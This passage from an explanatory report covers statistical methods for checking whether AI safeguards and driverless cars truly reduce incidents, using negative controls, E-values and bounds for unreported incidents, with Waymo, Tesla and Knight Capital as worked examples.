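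Finally, the analyst can add factors one at a time and see whether the estimate changes. In the German mammography study, the estimated gain in detection stopped changing once the researchers had adjusted for the AI's tag and the radiologists. Some results are less stable. Jang compared the share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across another car's path with the same share among human crashes, and used recorded vehicle movements to set an upper limit on the ratio. The limit was 0.57 to 0.76 in the unweighted comparisons. It rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the driverless cars' operating conditions, so the movement data alone no longer showed that these crashes were less common among driverless crashes.

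An estimate that stays stable as factors are added is reassuring only if those factors resemble the missing one. Suppose a company records whether a task involves files or email, but not how hard it is. Its safeguard prevents no incidents, and staff turn it on mostly for easy tasks of both kinds. As in the first section, 90% of guarded tasks are easy, compared with 30% of unguarded ones. Easy file tasks cause 1 incident per 1,000 and hard ones cause 10. Email tasks cause twice as many at each level of difficulty.

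| Hypothetical tasks | Share of guarded work | Share of unguarded work | Guarded incidents per 1,000 | Unguarded incidents per 1,000 | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 60% | 60% | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.26 |
| Email | 40% | 40% | 3.8 | 14.6 | 0.26 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.7 | 10.2 | 0.26 |

The entire 74% reduction is false even though the comparison passes all four checks: the two groups have the same mix of tasks, they overlap in both strata, and the ratio is the same in each stratum and after standardisation.

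### Outcomes the system should not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the safeguard cannot affect but that the suspected selection can. If tasks run with the safeguard also do better on that outcome, something other than the safeguard caused the difference. Suppose a safeguard reviews only file deletions. Tasks run with it have 70% fewer harmful deletions, but also 50% fewer factual errors in the agent's reports, which the safeguard does not review. If selection lowers both rates by the same proportion, the rate ratio due to the safeguard is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, a reduction of 40%.

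Evans's comparison of pedestrian deaths in his work on seat belts follows the same logic. Researchers can also keep the outcome and change the treatment. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations*, a study of whether shingles vaccination lowers the risk of dementia, repeated its analysis with flu vaccination instead. If people who accept the shingles vaccine are healthier or more careful than those who refuse it, the same is likely true of people who accept the flu vaccine. A similar apparent benefit from both would suggest selection, unless flu vaccination also protects against dementia.

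One way to test for unmeasured selection in robotaxi data is to compare how often the cars are hit from behind, since the following driver usually has more control over that crash. In the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers (rate ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.35 to 1.03). If Waymo's driving could not affect these crashes, the lower rate would suggest that its miles were easier than the human drivers' miles.

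Chance is one alternative explanation, because the ratio compares 13 crashes with about 22 expected and the interval includes 1. The count also depends on which incidents the researchers considered serious enough to report to the police. Across all operators, they rejected 209 rear-end crashes. Accepting nine more in which a driverless Waymo car was hit would have raised the count to about the expected number.

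Waymo's driving style could also affect how often its cars are hit from behind, since the driver behind has more time to react when a car slows smoothly than when it stops unexpectedly. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) studied automated test cars in California between 2014 and 2020. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers in SHRP 2. The rate for human drivers in business and industrial areas was 7.6, so the type of area explains part of the gap. The test cars were more likely to be hit while stopped than while moving, and Goodall considered their choice of where and when to stop a more plausible contributor than abrupt braking. His figures include minor contacts and cars with safety drivers, so they cannot be compared directly with the IIHS ratio, but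 they show that an automated car may influence how often others hit it.

The control can still provide a rough correction. With rear-ended cars excluded, Waymo's crash ratio was 0.28. If easier miles explained the whole shortfall in rear-end crashes and affected other crashes equally, the corrected ratio would be 0.28/0.60 = 0.47. Waymo would then have 53% fewer of these other crashes than human drivers, with an approximate 95% interval of 13% to 74% that accounts only for chance.

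That correction is too harsh if smoother driving caused the shortfall, because it removes a real benefit. It is too lenient if Waymo's stops led other drivers to hit its cars. Suppose Waymo's driving doubled the rate at which others hit it. The easier miles alone would then have produced a ratio of 0.30, and the corrected ratio would be about 0.94. The roads were probably not that much easier, since Chen and colleagues found that the streets where Waymo drove mostly had higher human crash rates than their counties as a whole. The rear-end result is therefore weak evidence of selection, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have been equally weak evidence against it.

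### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

When there is no good control, researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. They showed that a hidden cause could fully explain smokers' higher risk only if the ratio of its prevalence in smokers to its prevalence in nonsmokers was at least as large as the ratio of their cancer risks.

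Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter condition that combines two ratios. For a safeguard that appears to reduce harm, let a be how many times as common a risky condition is in the comparison group as in the guarded group. Let b be how many times as high the incident rate is under that condition. The hidden factor can raise the rate ratio by no more than the bounding factor B:

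True ratio ≤ observed ratio × B, where B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The formula describes the worst case. Suppose every unguarded task has the risky condition, but only 1/a of guarded tasks do. If a task without the condition has a risk of 1, the average risk is b for unguarded tasks and 1 + (b − 1)/a for guarded ones. Dividing the first by the second gives B.

The "without assumptions" in the title means only that Ding and VanderWeele can state which pairs of a and b could explain a result without assuming a form for the hidden factor, or even that there is only one. Anyone who claims that the real a and b are small is still making an assumption and has to defend it.

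The E-value reduces the bound to one number. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. The formula sets a and b equal. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts it, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. Setting B equal to the inverted ratio RR* gives a² − 2RR*a + RR* = 0, and the larger solution is the E-value:

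RR* = 1/RR

E = RR* + √(RR* × (RR* − 1))

Applying the same formula to the confidence limit nearest 1, which is the upper limit for a protective effect, gives a second E-value. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* treats this second E-value as the more important one. It equals 1 if the interval includes 1, because the data are then compatible with no effect. The E-values below were calculated for this report from ratios given earlier and were not published in the studies.

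| Comparison | Rate ratio | E-value | Confidence limit nearest 1 | E-value for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and human drivers, IIHS data | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| FSD and manual driving in Europe, same mix of roads | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| Autopilot and active safety features only, as published | 0.57 | 2.9 | – | – |
| The same, adjusted for road type | 0.90 | 1.5 | – | – |

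Waymo and FSD have the same E-value for the point estimate, but FSD's E-value for the confidence limit is much lower because FSD had only 12 collisions in Europe. Autopilot has no confidence interval because Tesla published no crash counts.

The definition in words can mislead, because one of a confounder's links can be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger. To explain away Waymo's ratio of 0.32, a condition 10 times as common in human driving would need to multiply the crash rate by only 4.1, while a condition 4 times as common would need to multiply it by 10.7. Neither link can be weaker than about 3.1, the limit given by Cornfield's reasoning.

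### Testing the bound on a known confounder

Road type offers a test of the method, because Goodall's adjustment for Autopilot supplies both ratios. Non-freeway roads made up 70% of miles with active safety features only and 7% of Autopilot miles, so a is 10. Crashes were 2.01 times as frequent there, so b is 2.01. In this calculation, which is not Goodall's, the bounding factor is

B = 10 × 2.01 / (10 + 2.01 − 1) ≈ 1.83

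An analyst who knew only these two ratios would conclude that road type could raise the published ratio from 0.57 to at most 1.04. Goodall's adjustment raised it to about 0.90. The bound holds, but it is loose because it allows for every comparison mile being off freeways, when in fact 70% were. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents a method that needs one fewer parameter and gave tighter bounds in some of its experiments.

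This example also shows how easy it is to misread an E-value. Autopilot's E-value was 2.9, and the crash ratio between road types was only 2.01, so an analyst who looked at the crash ratio alone would have dismissed road type. But the tenfold difference in exposure made road type strong enough to remove the whole benefit.

We can judge whether Waymo's E-value of 5.7 is large by comparing it with measured factors. Chen and colleagues' figures for time of day in San Francisco give an a of 2.4, for the late morning and early afternoon, and a b of 2.0 between the safest and most dangerous periods. The bounding factor is about 1.4, which could raise 0.32 to at most 0.45. The actual adjustment for time of day went the other way, because Waymo drove more at night. A single hidden factor would have to be far stronger than time of day to explain Waymo's result.

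Several weaker factors could together have the same effect. If four independent conditions each double the crash rate, and each applies to all human miles but only half of Waymo's, then each has a B of 1.33. The product of the four is about 3.2, enough to raise 0.32 to 1. Conditions that apply to every human mile are unrealistic, but the calculation shows why an E-value of 5.7 does not mean that a single factor must raise the crash rate nearly sixfold.

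### Disputes about E-values

Kaufman (2020) objected that the E-value is a sensitivity analysis "dumbed down to a single number" and has its usual meaning only under unrealistic conditions. The objection accompanied *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020), which surveyed papers that had reported E-values by the end of 2018. Of 87 articles, only 34 named a specific confounder that the analysis had left out, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit.

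*Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, is an example of the misuse of E-values that worries critics. It treats E-values above 1.25 as a general sign of causation. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.04, so this rule would count a 5% difference in risk between two groups as causal.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept in their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, that researchers have misused the measure, and say that they never proposed cut-offs. Whether an E-value is large depends on the outcome and on what the analysis already adjusts for. They agree that a large E-value gives little reassurance when the data lack several important confounders, and add that such data probably cannot answer the question at all. They recommend that researchers name the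 likely confounders, report the E-value for the confidence limit, and compare both with the strength of measured factors.

*Causality or confounding?* gives an example of the last piece of advice. Researchers found that women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Heavy drinking was a plausible confounder, and its known links with both antidepressant use and miscarriage were stronger than 2.17, so the researchers concluded that alcohol could explain the association.

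VanderWeele and Mathur's best argument is that researchers who don't report E-values often don't discuss unmeasured confounding at all, as in 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals. But Blum and colleagues suspected that researchers report E-values mainly when the values are large, and VanderWeele and Mathur think this will continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis. A safety team has the same incentive, so before it sees the result, it should commit to reporting the calculation.

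Sjölander and Greenland (2022) answer the question in their title, *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, with "Both and neither!" The driving examples support both criticisms. The bound was too pessimistic about road type because it assumed the worst possible distribution of miles. An E-value can also be too optimistic because it covers only confounding, not errors such as unreported crashes.

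### Incidents that nobody reported

Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, handle missing outcomes by considering the most extreme values they could have. The first section used one for a company that knew it had lost 30 task logs. Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from public reports, so the analyst has to assume a maximum number.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose such bounds for AI incident databases. They explain that the range widens as the unreported share grows, but do not calculate one. If m₁ is the share of the AI system's incidents that are missing and m₀ is the share missing from the comparison group, then

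True ratio = observed ratio × (1 − m₀) / (1 − m₁)

The next table applies this to Waymo's ratio of 0.32. The lower bound assumes that only human crashes are missing, and the upper bound assumes that only Waymo's are.

| Largest share that could be missing from either group (hypothetical) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 68% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

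If no comparable human crashes are missing, 68% of Waymo's would have to be missing for its advantage to disappear. This is the same threshold as the 139 rejected incidents calculated earlier. If half of the comparable human crashes were also missing, the threshold would rise to 84%.

Jang's checks suggest how large such errors can be. Some federal reports named a police agency in a separate field, but the language model labelled 46.3% of them not reportable because their written descriptions did not mention police. If the IIHS researchers had missed the same share of Waymo's reportable crashes and no human crashes were missing, the ratio would be about 0.60. Unreported crashes alone are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's result, though they could contribute alongside confounding.

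For AI incident databases, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If up to 90% of incidents could be missing from either group, an observed ratio of 0.32 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.03 to 3.2. Capture-recapture can suggest a minimum number of missing incidents, but calculating these bounds requires a maximum.

Selection also affects the main formula in Srivastava and Sah's paper, which divides the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

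Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. The formula assumes that P(F) does not depend on how much automation a company uses, which the researchers acknowledge may be false. Suppose a company fully automates easy tasks, which fail 1% of the time, and has people review hard ones, which fail 8% of the time. Failures cause harm in 80% of automated cases and 10% of reviewed ones. Both groups have a harm rate of 0.8%, so review appears useless, even though it prevents seven-eighths of the harm that failures on the hard tasks would otherwise cause.

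Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They divide that loss by 0.9 times an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But they chose this deployment because it failed. If it had been the only failure among 1,000 similar deployments, the loss would have been the same but the failure rate would have been 0.1%. The paper's own list of data requirements includes the number of deployments the incidents came from, which this calculation lacks.
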